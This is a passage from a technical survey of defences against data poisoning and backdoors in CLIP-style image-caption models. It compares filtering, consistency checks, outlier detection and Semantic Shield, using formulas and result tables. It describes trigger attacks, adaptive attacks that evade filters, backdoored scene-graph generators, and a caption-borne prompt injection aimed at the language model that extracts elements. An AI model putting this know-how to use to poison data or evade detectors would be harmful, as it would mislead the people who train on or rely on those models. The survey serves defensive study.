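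The parser's output is equally well formed for both captions, so it can't be used to tell that one is false. If the defender used the boat caption for fine-tuning, "small boat moored in harbour" would be treated as the correct text for a picture of a dog. This is why Xun and colleagues need clean pairs. The questions do distinguish the captions, because the answer to both questions about the boat should be "no" for the dog photograph. The table omits BDetCLIP's descriptions because they are the same whichever caption the photograph has.

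### Measuring quality and cost

Ishmam and Thomas checked the element lists with two matching tests on 1,000 samples. Language models correctly picked which of five captions matched a list 91% of the time, and which of five lists matched a caption 93% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

These tests are fairly easy because the wrong options were random, and a list with "long tail" and "fur coat" is unlikely to describe a bus. They also don't use the image. A more useful test would use wrong options similar to the right one, such as a kayak when the answer is a sailing boat, and have people mark which elements they can see in the image.

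Changing the language model or the number of elements it lists made little difference to the finished defence. With 3, 5 or 7 elements per sample, and with Mistral-7B in place of Vicuna, the attacker's target ranked first for at most 2.3% of test images in every attack tried. This is reassuring about the choice of language model, but the rates are all so close to zero that a difference in quality would be hard to detect. The attacks also weren't designed to exploit the element lists.

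Generating elements for Flickr30k took about 30 minutes with Mistral-7B, and the defender has to do it only once. If that time covers all roughly 159,000 captions, the same setup would take about nine and a half hours for 3 million captions and about 52 days for 400 million. Splitting the larger job across many machines would make it feasible.

Class descriptions cost less because there are few classes. Generating both kinds of text for the 101 classes of Food-101, a collection of food photographs, cost Niu and colleagues $2.50 with GPT-4 and $0.48 with GPT-4o. At the GPT-4 rate, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would cost about $25. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, each took under half an hour, and their texts worked about as well for detection as GPT-4's.

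Question-based checks probably need the most compute at web scale. With VDC, ChatGPT can write the questions once per label, but the vision-language model has to answer several for every image. HMGIE also needs new questions for every caption, often over several rounds.

### How extraction fails

A list derived from a poisoned caption describes the attacker's target. The list is useful when the defender compares it with the image, but adding it to the training text without that comparison is harmful because it attaches several more boat phrases to a dog photograph. Tests that match the list against the caption can't reveal the problem, since "hull" and "mast" fit the false caption very well. The warning sign is a list that agrees with the caption but has low similarity to the image.

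An attacker who knows about the check can try to remove that sign by writing a caption with details that match the image. For example, "A brown wooden boat on the soil beside a fence" would yield several elements that the garden photograph does show. Questions about the boat should still reveal the mismatch, but a score averaged over all the details might not.

Charts and abstract text can cause false alarms. A caption such as "quarterly revenue by region" might give "coloured bars" and "axis labels", which fit thousands of other charts, and "never give up" implies nothing visible. The lists of extracted elements are then generic or match the image poorly, so a clean image-caption pair resembles a poisoned one. A defender could run the caption-matching test on every list and send pairs that fail to a different filter, since removing them would strip the dataset of charts and slogans.

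The encoders that choose the top five elements must be trustworthy. If they contain the attacker's backdoor, they may place a dog image containing the trigger close to "hull" and "water" and let the false pair pass. A clean encoder can also misjudge an image with an optimised trigger such as BadCLIP's. One precaution is to score the elements with two encoders that different groups trained on different data, and to inspect the pairs on which they disagree. Question-based checks have the same weakness, since a vision-language model can inherit a compromised image encoder. With VDC's label-specific questions, a model that outputs "yes" too often would also let false labels through, even without tampering.

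An attacker can also use a caption to manipulate the language model that reads it. The Flickr30k prompt includes the caption as ordinary text, so an attacker could write "a small boat moored in the harbour" and add an instruction to list fur, paws and a tail. If the model complied, the elements would match the dog photograph and the false caption would still enter training. Ishmam and Thomas acknowledge that their defence doesn't rule out such attacks. The matching test could help here too, because the list wouldn't fit its caption, provided that the model running the test doesn't follow the same instruction. Generating elements from fixed category names avoids the problem because the attacker's text never enters the prompt.

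### Backdoors in scene-graph generators

A scene-graph generator is a model that finds the objects in an image and predicts relations between them. Its output would be a natural way to check a caption such as "a man behind a car", but none of these procedures builds a graph from the image. The parser in CleanerCLIP reads only text, so a trigger in an image can't affect it.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, show that an attacker can backdoor a scene graph generator. Their trigger is a small green square near the corner of the image. When it is present, the generator changes relations that point to a car to "in front of", so "man behind car" becomes "man in front of car". The objects and other relations mostly stay the same.

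They fine-tuned clean generators on a training set with 530 poisoned images, 0.7% of the total. The attack counted as a success if the false relation appeared among the generator's 100 highest-ranked relations. This happened for 59.0% of the targeted relations with OvSGTR, which can also predict relations missing from its training data, 43.3% with a version limited to a fixed list, and 48.5% with RelationFormer. On clean images, the false relation appeared 0%, 0% and 4.7% of the time, respectively, and recall of correct relations fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, so ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor.

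The attacker must control the training for this attack to work. When Chang and colleagues used the same poisoned images without their special training losses, adding the trigger hardly increased the number of false relations. The main risk is therefore a downloaded generator that someone else has altered.

In all three models, the trigger worked mainly through a component that summarises the whole image. Replacing that summary with one from an untriggered copy of the same picture reduced the attack's effect to zero in both OvSGTR models and to one percentage point in RelationFormer. A defender who receives only the triggered picture has no such copy, so they cannot use this method to remove the backdoor.

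This backdoor is hard to defend against mainly because it is selective. A generator with the backdoor could confirm a false caption about a man in front of a car and still identify the man and the car correctly, so testing it on objects alone would not reveal the problem.

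## Removing suspicious image-caption pairs before training

A defender who has access to the training data can give every pair a suspicion score, delete the pairs above some threshold and train on the rest. The score can be based on the similarity between image and caption, on an outside model's check of whether they match, or on how isolated the image is in a model's embedding space. These scores rest on different assumptions about poisoned pairs, so an attack that gets past one may not get past another.

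### Filtering by similarity

The simplest filter embeds each image and caption with an existing CLIP model and deletes pairs whose embeddings have a low cosine similarity, called the CLIPScore. Yang and colleagues proposed this filter in their study of poisoned image search. It assumes that false captions match their images less well than accurate captions do, and that the CLIP model itself has not been poisoned.

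On average, false captions fit their images worse than true ones do. Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, and CLIPScore detected the poisoned pairs with an average AUROC of 0.96. But catching every poisoned pair also meant flagging 45.84% of the clean pairs. Against a plain patch trigger, the AUROC was 0.996, and catching every poisoned pair still meant flagging 34% of the clean ones.

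A high AUROC is compatible with such a high cost because AUROC averages over all the poisoned pairs, while the cost of full detection depends on the one that looks most honest. Suppose 99% of the poisoned pairs look more suspicious than every clean pair, and each of the remaining 1% looks less suspicious than 34% of the clean pairs. The AUROC is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0.66\approx 0.997$$

If 15,000 pairs in a dataset of 3 million are poisoned, a filter that removes 99% of the poisoned pairs misses 150. To catch those too, the defender has to lower the threshold until the filter also removes about a million clean pairs.

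If an attacker puts a boat caption on thousands of random photographs, a few will happen to show water or a boat, and those pairs will seem fairly well matched. An optimised trigger makes poisoned pairs even harder to detect because it raises the image-caption similarity that the filter measures. Against BadCLIP, catching every poisoned pair with CLIPScore meant also removing 65% of the clean pairs.

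### Checking consistency with an outside model

VDC, the question-based method of Zhu and colleagues, is based on the assumption that a trigger changes some pixels without changing what the picture shows. A vision-language model's answers to questions about the picture should therefore still contradict the false label. Accidental labelling errors produce the same contradiction, so VDC finds those too. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it makes a flagged pair weak evidence of an attack.

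VDC did much worse on web captions than on labelled datasets, where it caught nearly every poisoned image with few false alarms. *BadCLIP++* reports a test on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned. VDC caught 85% to 89% of the poisoned pairs from nine earlier attacks and wrongly flagged 20% to 29% of the clean pairs. It caught only 64% of the poisoned pairs from BadCLIP and 58% from BadCLIP++, whose poisoned captions are partly true.

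At these rates, VDC flagged about 1,340 poisoned pairs and 144,000 clean ones with the plain patch trigger, so less than 1% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. The test comes from a paper presenting an attack, whose authors may not have tuned VDC as carefully as its developers would. But web captions are hard to check in any case, since they may name a person, place or event that cannot be confirmed from the picture.

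### Finding outliers in embedding space

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, the defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect data and examines where it places each image, without checking whether the caption is true. If the model has learned a backdoor, it places the triggered images in a tight cluster far from everything else. When poisoning is rare, a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains few triggered images, so most of a triggered image's nearest neighbours in the batch are clean and far away.

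The study compares several ways to measure this isolation, and its main one is dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO). Write $d_k(q)$ for the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, counting both images and captions as neighbours. With $k=16$ and $N_k(q)$ for the set of those neighbours, the score is

$$\mathrm{DAO}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

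The ratio compares the isolation of $q$ with that of its neighbour $o$. The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how fast the number of points around $o$ grows with distance. If the 16th nearest neighbour of $q$ is at a distance of 0.6, and each neighbour of $q$ has its 16th nearest neighbour at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. The score is then 1.5 if the exponent is 1, and about 7.6 if it is 5. In a region with more dimensions, a slightly larger radius should take in many more points, so it is more surprising for the 16th neighbour of $q$ to be 1.5 times as far away.

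When the defender trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, DAO's AUROC was at least 0.987 for every attack that used false captions, including targeted poisoning of a single image. To catch 95% of the images with a plain patch, the defender had to remove only 0.28% of the clean pairs. For the label-consistent attack, where the captions are true, the defender had to remove 11%.

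The results were much weaker with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Detecting the same 95% of poisoned pairs meant also removing 30% of the clean pairs for the patch attack and 80% for the label-consistent attack, although that attack barely worked on this model. The study therefore recommends training a ResNet-50 only for detection, then training the defender's chosen model on the cleaned data. A simpler score also did better than DAO in several of the transformer tests. For a faint pattern over the whole image, the distance to the 16th neighbour had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.845 for DAO.

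Scoring the 2.3 million pairs still available from Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The extra training run takes much more compute, about 100 GPU-hours.

DAO also assumes that poisoned pairs are rare. With a patch trigger in 5% of the data, its AUROC was 0.997, but at 10% it fell to 0.65 because too many of a triggered image's neighbours were also triggered. Raising $k$ to 256 brought the AUROC back to nearly 1. An attacker is unlikely to control 10% of a web dataset, so very small attacks are probably a more serious gap. The test of targeted poisoning used a rate of 0.01%, or roughly 230 copies of the chosen image, so it doesn't show whether DAO would work against an attack with only three copies.

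The study includes one adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the model with an added penalty on the outlier scores of poisoned images. Detection improved slightly, but this is only mildly reassuring, because in practice a defender using DAO trains the detection model and the attacker can change only the data. *BadCLIP++* tests DAO in a setting closer to this. DAO caught 68% of the BadCLIP++ pairs and between 73% and 94% of the pairs from ten other attacks, well below what the DAO paper suggests. *BadCLIP++* gives no false positive rate for DAO, so a strict threshold could explain part of the difference.

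### CASCADE: comparing the caption with a generated one

CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, combines a consistency check with a search for clusters of similar captions. It needs a clean CLIP model and ClipCap, an image captioning system. ClipCap uses a small network to map an image's embedding to a text representation, from which a language model can write a caption. CASCADE uses only the small network.

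#### The consistency gap

For an image $x$ with caption $t$, the network produces a generated text embedding $\hat t$. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the consistency gap is

$$\Delta=\left|\,s(x,\hat t)-s(x,t)\,\right|$$

Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with its generated text, 0.27 with its correct caption and 0.08 with the boat caption. The gap is 0.04 for the correct pair and 0.23 for the false one. A dark, blurred photograph might have a similarity of only 0.15 with its generated text and 0.12 with a correct caption. Its CLIPScore would be almost as low as that of the boat pair, but its gap is only 0.03. The gap therefore corrects for images that score low with any text.

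The correction has a drawback. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a careful, unpoisoned caption that fits the image much better than the generated text also produces a large gap.

#### Three groups of pairs

CASCADE next fits a Gaussian mixture to the gaps. This describes their distribution as a weighted sum of three bell curves:

$$P(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\phi_i\,\mathcal{N}(\Delta\mid\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

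Each curve has a weight $\phi_i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The curve with the lowest mean should represent mostly clean pairs. For each pair, CASCADE computes the probability that its gap belongs to that curve, which is the curve's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. If the probability exceeds 0.8, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. It puts the 100 pairs with the largest gaps into a reference set of presumed poisoned pairs and leaves the others undecided.

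The AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.8 with one curve and highest with three. This stage is also very strict about which pairs it accepts. When Chen and colleagues trained only on the accepted pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 30%, compared with 60% on clean data, so the next stage has to recover clean pairs from the undecided group.

#### The conformal p-value

To sort the undecided pairs, CASCADE compares their captions with the 100 captions in the reference set $R$ and no longer looks at the images. A caption's nonconformity score is its average distance from the reference captions:

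$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t'\in R}s(t,t')$$

Each reference caption gets a score $\alpha_i$ in the same way, using the other 99. The p-value of an undecided caption with score $\alpha$ is then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{101}$$

A small p-value means that the caption is further from the reference set than nearly all the reference captions are from each other. CASCADE accepts an image-caption pair as clean if $p\le\varepsilon$, a threshold the defender chooses. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it accepts the pair if at most four of the 100 reference captions score at least as high as the pair does.

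This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. If a poisoned caption is exchangeable with the reference captions, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. The probability that CASCADE accepts it as clean is then at most $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee only limits how often poisoned pairs pass the second stage. It doesn't limit how many clean pairs the defender loses, and it doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted. If all 15,000 poisoned pairs in a dataset reached the second stage, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would allow about 750 of them through. With 100 reference captions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so a defender who wants to recover any undecided pairs can't set $\varepsilon$ below that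 and has to allow for about 150 poisoned pairs.

Exchangeability also holds only approximately. CASCADE selects pairs with large gaps for the reference set, so the set contains the most obvious mismatches rather than a random sample of the poisoned pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable because 92% to 98% of the reference pairs were actually poisoned, depending on the attack. They give no such figure for the label-consistent attack, where the gap probably works worst. Even an entirely poisoned reference set can be unrepresentative, for instance if it contains captions for only one of the attacker's targets. This didn't cause much trouble in tests with three targets at once, where the AUROC stayed above 0.98.

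Poisoning would probably be harder to detect if it were rarer than in these tests, where the lowest rate was 0.3%, or about 9,000 pairs in 3 million. If a dataset contains only three poisoned pairs, at least 97 of the 100 reference pairs must be clean. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of a smaller reference set with clean pairs, the AUROC fell to about 0.92 for most attacks and 0.88 for BadCLIP.

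### Detection results on Conceptual Captions

The table shows the share of clean pairs that each filter flags when its threshold is low enough to catch every poisoned pair. All the figures come from Chen and colleagues and are for data in which 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned.

| Attack | CASCADE | DAO | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 3.54% | 2.06% | 34.11% |
| Faint pattern (Blended) | 3.20% | 3.33% | 29.11% |
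| Slight warp (WaNet) | 3.63% | 7.32% | 49.01% |
| Mismatched pairs (mmPoison) | 3.77% | 11.13% | 55.14% |
| Label-consistent | 11.51% | 18.94% | 40.26% |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 15.44% | 8.68% | 64.77% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 5.79% | 7.85% | 45.84% |

CASCADE has the lowest average, but DAO does better against BadNets and BadCLIP. The BadCLIP result makes sense because the generated text probably moves towards the target along with the image's embedding, which would shrink the gap. DAO looks for isolated images and doesn't depend on a mismatch.

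The DAO column may be unreliable. A filter that detects every poisoned pair at a false positive rate of $f$ must have an AUROC of at least $1-f$. DAO's rate of 2.06% for BadNets therefore implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but Chen and colleagues report 0.953. For Blended, the minimum is 0.967, but they report 0.845. These two AUROCs and two others exactly match the results that *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* gives for ViT-B/16, although Chen and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50. The comparison seems to mix results from different set-ups, so an average difference of two percentage points doesn't establish that CASCADE is better than DAO. The gap between either method and CLIPScore is much larger.

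### What full detection costs

Of 3 million pairs with 0.5% poisoned, 15,000 are poisoned and 2,985,000 are clean. The table gives the results at full detection.

| Filter | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned share of removed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 173,000 | 8.0% |
| DAO | 234,000 | 6.0% |
| CLIPScore | 1,368,000 | 1.1% |

Filtering removes nearly the same number of clean pairs however small the attack is, even when there is no attack. With only 300 poisoned pairs, CASCADE would still remove about 174,000 clean ones at the same false positive rate.

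The loss of accuracy from filtering may be acceptable. In the DAO study, removing the most isolated 10% of a dataset with a patch backdoor lowered ImageNet accuracy from 17.0% to 16.2%, while average accuracy over seven test sets rose slightly. Many of the removed pairs were of little use, such as placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available. However, models with 17% accuracy are not a very sensitive test of the harm from filtering. Average accuracy could also hide losses in particular subjects, especially if the filter removes charts or unusual photographs more often than ordinary photographs.

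A harder problem is that defenders can't tell which threshold would catch every poisoned pair without already knowing which pairs are poisoned. With thresholds set in advance, CASCADE caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned pairs in tests with five attacks, and DAO caught 94% to 98%. Missing 2% of 15,000 poisoned pairs leaves 300, or 0.01% of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor succeeded half the time with that many, although the models that Chen and colleagues trained on filtered data had an average attack success rate of only 0.12%.

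### Attacks designed against CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. All three use a trigger that makes the image resemble the false caption, which should shrink the consistency gap. Two also vary the captions, by paraphrasing them or writing separate descriptions of the target, so that they cluster less tightly.

CASCADE's false positive rate at full detection rose from 5.79% to 8.76% with the new trigger alone, 10.99% with paraphrases and 11.38% with separate descriptions. In the 3-million-pair example, 11.38% means losing about 340,000 clean pairs, roughly twice as many as before, though CASCADE would still keep about 89% of the clean data.

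Chen and colleagues suggest that the consistency gap persisted because the attacker optimised the trigger against CLIP's embeddings but not against the captioning network. If that is right, an attacker who also targets the captioning network would be a harder test. In tests with ordinary attacks, the defence worked about as well with other captioning models, so a defender could at least keep the choice of model private.

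### What knowledge adds to clustering

A consistency check can flag a single false pair, such as a dog photograph with a boat caption, because it tests each pair separately. Clustering needs enough poisoned pairs to form a recognisable group, or at least to change the model that the defender trains for detection. The outside knowledge used in a consistency check is therefore most valuable against small attacks, such as the one that needs only three pairs, though the defender would still have to discard many clean pairs to remove the poisoned ones.

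Clustering has an advantage over consistency checks when the caption is true. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tested DAO on Conceptual Captions without any added poison and found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. When a trigger computed from these pictures was pasted onto ImageNet photographs, the paper's own model matched 92% of the altered photographs to the cake caption, and a publicly available model trained on a larger dataset matched 99%. This looks like a backdoor that nobody planted. A consistency check would keep all 798 pairs, since the pictures do show birthday cakes.

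As a control, they ran the same procedure with great white sharks as the target, and those triggers worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the cake trigger started from a picture of the cake, while the shark triggers started from random noise.

CASCADE's second stage also relies heavily on clustering. The attackers in most of these tests fill fixed templates with the target's name, so the poisoned captions are nearly identical and lie close together in the text space. The p-value measures this closeness, not whether the captions are true. A clean photograph of a banana with an accurate caption could therefore be removed if it ends up in the undecided group while "banana" is the target. The adaptive tests suggest that varying the wording alone doesn't remove the cluster, probably because CLIP places captions about the same object near each other however they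 are phrased.

Neither stage of CASCADE checks for fine-grained details such as a hull or a mast. A defender could add this by running a question-based check on the 188,000 pairs that CASCADE removes in the 3-million-pair example and restoring those that pass to the dataset. This would take about a sixteenth of the computation needed to check the whole dataset. But if VDC performed as it did on web captions with a patch trigger, it would restore about 123,000 clean pairs and 1,600 poisoned ones, which is more than enough for a working backdoor. At the accuracy it reached on labelled images, it would restore about 168,000 clean pairs and at most 30 poisoned ones. Both estimates optimistically assume that VDC's errors are unrelated to CASCADE's, although both methods are likely to flag clean pairs with vague or unusual captions.

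## Training on untrusted pairs with knowledge-guided attention

A filter must keep or delete each pair, and most of the pairs it deletes are clean. A defender who controls training can instead keep every pair and limit what the model learns from the suspicious ones. Ishmam and Thomas designed Semantic Shield to do this and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2024. During training, it compares the parts of each image with knowledge elements such as "hull" or "brown fur". It discourages the image encoder from using parts that match no element, and it gives less weight to pairs that match poorly overall. The finished model doesn't use the elements, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary CLIP model.

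### Why shared details should help

Ishmam and Thomas build on the fact that different kinds of objects share many details. Dogs and cats both have fur, paws and sharp teeth, and both appear on green grass. If an attacker captions dogs as boats, the false pairs link fur and paws with boats, but correct pairs about cats still link those features with animals. A model that recognises a dog mainly by these details should therefore be harder to mislead than one that learns each dog photograph as a whole.

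This argument applies to targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to find. The argument for backdoors relies on the earlier point that a trigger covers a different detail in each image.

Neither argument protects an ordinary CLIP model, because it can use anything in the image that lowers the loss. In the earlier example of the dog, the street and the cake, the square was the easiest thing to use. Semantic Shield therefore changes the loss so that relying on the square results in a higher loss.

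### Scoring an image against a list of elements

A vision transformer produces an embedding for each image patch and one for the whole image. Here $v_p$ is the embedding of patch $p$, and $k_q^c$ is the embedding of element $q$ on list $c$. COCO has one list per object category, and Flickr30k has one per caption in the training batch.

For image $i$ and list $c$, with $n$ patches and $m$ elements, Ishmam and Thomas print this score:

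$$\omega_i^c=\max_{q}\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{m}v_p\cdot k_q^c\right)$$

A second score, $\hat\omega_i^c$, has a minimum in place of the maximum. The formula cannot be quite right, because the inner sum already includes every element. The maximum then has nothing left to choose from, and the two scores are always equal. According to the text, the maximum selects the best-aligned element and the minimum the worst, which suggests dropping the sum over elements:

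$$\omega_i^c=\max_{q}\sum_{p=1}^{n}v_p\cdot k_q^c$$

This is the total similarity between the image's patches and the element that fits them best.

### The alignment loss

The training data doesn't record which patch shows a paw. It records only which list goes with which image, so the model has to work out the rest. The alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{KE}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[y_i^c\log\sigma(\omega_i^c)+(1-y_i^c)\log\left(1-\sigma(\hat\omega_i^c)\right)\right]$$

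Here $C$ is the number of lists, and $y_i^c$ is 1 if list $c$ belongs to image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training raises the score of the best-fitting element in a list that belongs to the image and lowers the score of the worst-fitting element in every other list. It lowers only that one score because the other lists can include details that the image does show. For example, the list for cats includes fur, and lowering its score for a dog photograph would wrongly teach the model that the dog has no fur.

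### The attention penalty

Aligning patches with elements doesn't stop the image encoder from using the trigger. The second part of the method acts on attention, the mechanism by which a vision transformer combines information from different patches. Each layer computes three vectors for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. With $Q$ and $K$ for the tables of queries and keys, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the attention weights are

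$$\alpha=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the patches' values. A backdoored encoder can give a large weight to the patch that contains the trigger.

The penalty has the same form as the alignment loss, with the attention weight in place of the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Att}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\alpha_i^c\log\sigma(\alpha_i^c\omega_i^c)+(1-\alpha_i^c)\log\left(1-\sigma(\alpha_i^c\hat\omega_i^c)\right)\right]$$

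Ishmam and Thomas intend this to make the attention on each patch proportional to how well the patch matches an element, so a checkerboard patch should get little attention.

### The weight on each pair

The contrastive loss still pulls a false caption and its image together. The third part of the method reduces this pull by multiplying each pair's contribution by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{W}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lambda_i=\max_{c}\,\omega_i^c$$

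Here $\ell_i$ is the sum of the two penalties for pair $i$ in the ordinary contrastive loss. The printed formula omits a logarithm from one penalty and a sum from the other, but the intended formula is clear.

The final objective adds the weighted contrastive loss to the attention penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mu_1\mathcal{L}_{W}+\mu_2\mathcal{L}_{Att}$$

Both multipliers are 1. The alignment loss does not appear in this objective.

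### A worked batch

All the similarities, scores and attention shares in this example are invented. The batch has three pairs: a brown dog with the caption "a brown dog digging in the dirt", a street with an honest caption, and a second photograph of a brown dog, with the trigger square in one corner and the caption "a small boat moored in the harbour". Four regions stand in for the image patches, and the boat caption has three elements. These are the similarities for the poisoned pair:

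| Region | Wooden planks | Water | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Soil | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Fence | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Square | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Averaging over the regions instead of summing gives 0.10 for planks, 0.04 for water and 0.06 for rope. The poisoned pair therefore scores 0.10 against its own list, because of the fence. Suppose the two honest pairs each score 0.30 against their own lists.

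Suppose also that each image has a similarity of 0.30 with the caption that describes it and 0.05 with the other two. The poisoned photograph shows a dog, so it is closest to the clean dog caption. The table shows the image-to-caption half of the loss at a temperature of 0.07. The rate $(1-p)/\tau$ measures how strongly each pair changes the model.

| Pair | Penalty | Rate | Weight | Weighted rate |
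|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, honest caption | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Street, honest caption | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Dog with square, boat caption | 3.63 | 13.9 | 0.10 | 1.39 |

Weighting reduces the poisoned pair's effect on the model from about 18 times that of an honest pair to about 6 times. An attacker could roughly cancel this threefold reduction by adding three times as many poisoned pairs.

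The attention penalty should reduce the effect further. Suppose the encoder gives 55% of its attention to the square, 20% to the fur, 15% to the soil and 10% to the fence. If we multiply each share by the region's best match in the first table and rescale the shares to total 100%, the square's share falls to 27% and the fence's rises to 35%. The penalty should push training in the same direction, though it doesn't rescale attention directly. The model may then learn something false about fences, but this helps the attacker less because clean pairs with fences will contradict it.

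However, these weights compare each image only with its own list. The printed formula for $\lambda_i$ takes the highest score over all the lists, including the one for the honest dog caption in the same batch. The poisoned photograph might score 0.27 against "brown fur, paws, loose soil", which would make its weight 0.27 and leave it with nine-tenths of the influence of an honest pair with the same penalty. On COCO, the list for dogs is always among the 80, so the printed weight would rarely distinguish a dog captioned as a boat from an honest pair. Elsewhere, Ishmam and Thomas describe the weight as an average, and as the overall alignment between the image and its elements. A score against the pair's own list would fit their explanation much better than the printed maximum.

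### How they tested it

Ishmam and Thomas used one model design, which combined a ViT-B/16 image encoder with a text encoder similar to BERT. The image encoder had already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so it could probably tell dogs from boats before it saw any poisoned pairs. The researchers then trained the model on COCO or Flickr30k for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128.

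The three backdoor attacks poisoned 0.01% of the training pairs, about 60 on COCO and 13 on Flickr30k. The dog-to-boat attack poisoned far more, 0.24% of COCO and 0.065% of Flickr30k. A further attack planted two false links at once. Each test used 100 attacked images, a small sample for telling good defences apart, and measured how often the trained model retrieved a caption about the attacker's target.

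With sixty poisoned pairs, the undefended COCO model ranked a target caption first for 91% of images with a visible patch. Carlini and Terzis used five times as many pairs to reach a 50% success rate. When Ishmam and Thomas lowered the poisoning rate on COCO to 0.001%, or about six pairs, the visible patch still worked on roughly 85% of images or more. The smaller dataset and the pretrained image encoder may explain part of the difference from Carlini and Terzis's result.

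### Results

The table gives Hit@1 on COCO as a percentage, and lower is better. CleanCLIP is the defence by Bansal and colleagues. RoCLIP pairs some training images with a similar caption instead of their own. Ishmam and Thomas reimplemented RoCLIP because its code was not yet public.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | RoCLIP, re-implemented | Semantic Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 90.66 | 5.35 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
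| Coarsened colours (BPP) | 100 | 36.12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 100 | 8.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dogs to boats | 18.0 | 3.39 | 2.12 | 0.04 |
| Two links: dogs to boats | 77.12 | 57.69 | 3.45 | 2.23 |
| Two links: trains to zebras | 55.32 | 69.49 | 4.49 | 0.0 |

Semantic Shield reduces the success rate of every attack to nearly zero, even when a target caption anywhere in the top ten counts as a success. Under the dog-to-boat attack, a boat caption appeared in the top ten for 2.54% of the images, compared with 82% without a defence. On Flickr30k, the defended model retrieved no target caption in its top ten for any of the three backdoors. When four false links were planted at once, the highest Hit@1 was 2.23% on COCO and 1.78% on Flickr30k.

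The advantage over CleanCLIP is largest when there are two false links. CleanCLIP barely helps in that case, and for trains and zebras its Hit@1 is higher than with no defence. Ishmam and Thomas also compared their method with Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older defence for ordinary classifiers that isolates poisoned samples by their unusual gradients. It cut the visible patch attack's success rate to 6.23% on COCO but had no effect on the warping attack.

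On COCO, the defence only slightly reduces retrieval accuracy in ordinary use. For finding images from captions, Recall@10 was 75.13% for a model trained on clean data, 74.99% for the undefended model with the patch backdoor and 74.22% for the defended one. The drop was larger in one case on Flickr30k, where, with two false links, Recall@10 for finding captions from images was 68.14% without the defence and 62.12% with it. A difference of six percentage points could matter to someone running a search engine, though Ishmam and Thomas call the loss slight.

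RoCLIP defends about as well as Semantic Shield against the COCO backdoors, and slightly better against the visible patch. (The supplement's text gives RoCLIP's Hit@1 for the visible patch as 0.0, but its table gives 0.7.) RoCLIP did worse at ordinary retrieval in this comparison. Its Recall@10 was 58.74% for finding images and 56.21% for finding captions, compared with 74.22% and 79.46% for Semantic Shield.

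This comparison may be unfair to RoCLIP. Ishmam and Thomas describe it as randomly altering images and captions but don't mention its main step, swapping captions. If they tested it without that step, the results are weak evidence about RoCLIP.

A few of the other printed figures must also be wrong. Hit@k cannot fall as k rises, since the top five results include the top one. But for the visible patch on Flickr30k, Anti-Backdoor Learning has a Hit@1 of 4.67% and a Hit@5 of 2.21%, and smaller reversals appear in two other places. Correcting these errors would not change the ranking of the methods, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a percentage point.

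It is also unclear why dogs-to-boats rises from 18% to 77% on the undefended COCO model when the attacker adds a second link. The number of poisoned dog pairs should be about the same in both attacks, and there is no such jump on Flickr30k.

### Which part does the work

Ishmam and Thomas trained several versions of the method on COCO. These are the Hit@1 percentages for four of the attacks:

| Training loss | Visible patch | Coarsened colours | Dogs to boats | Two links: dogs to boats |
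|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 90.66 | 100 | 18.0 | 77.12 |
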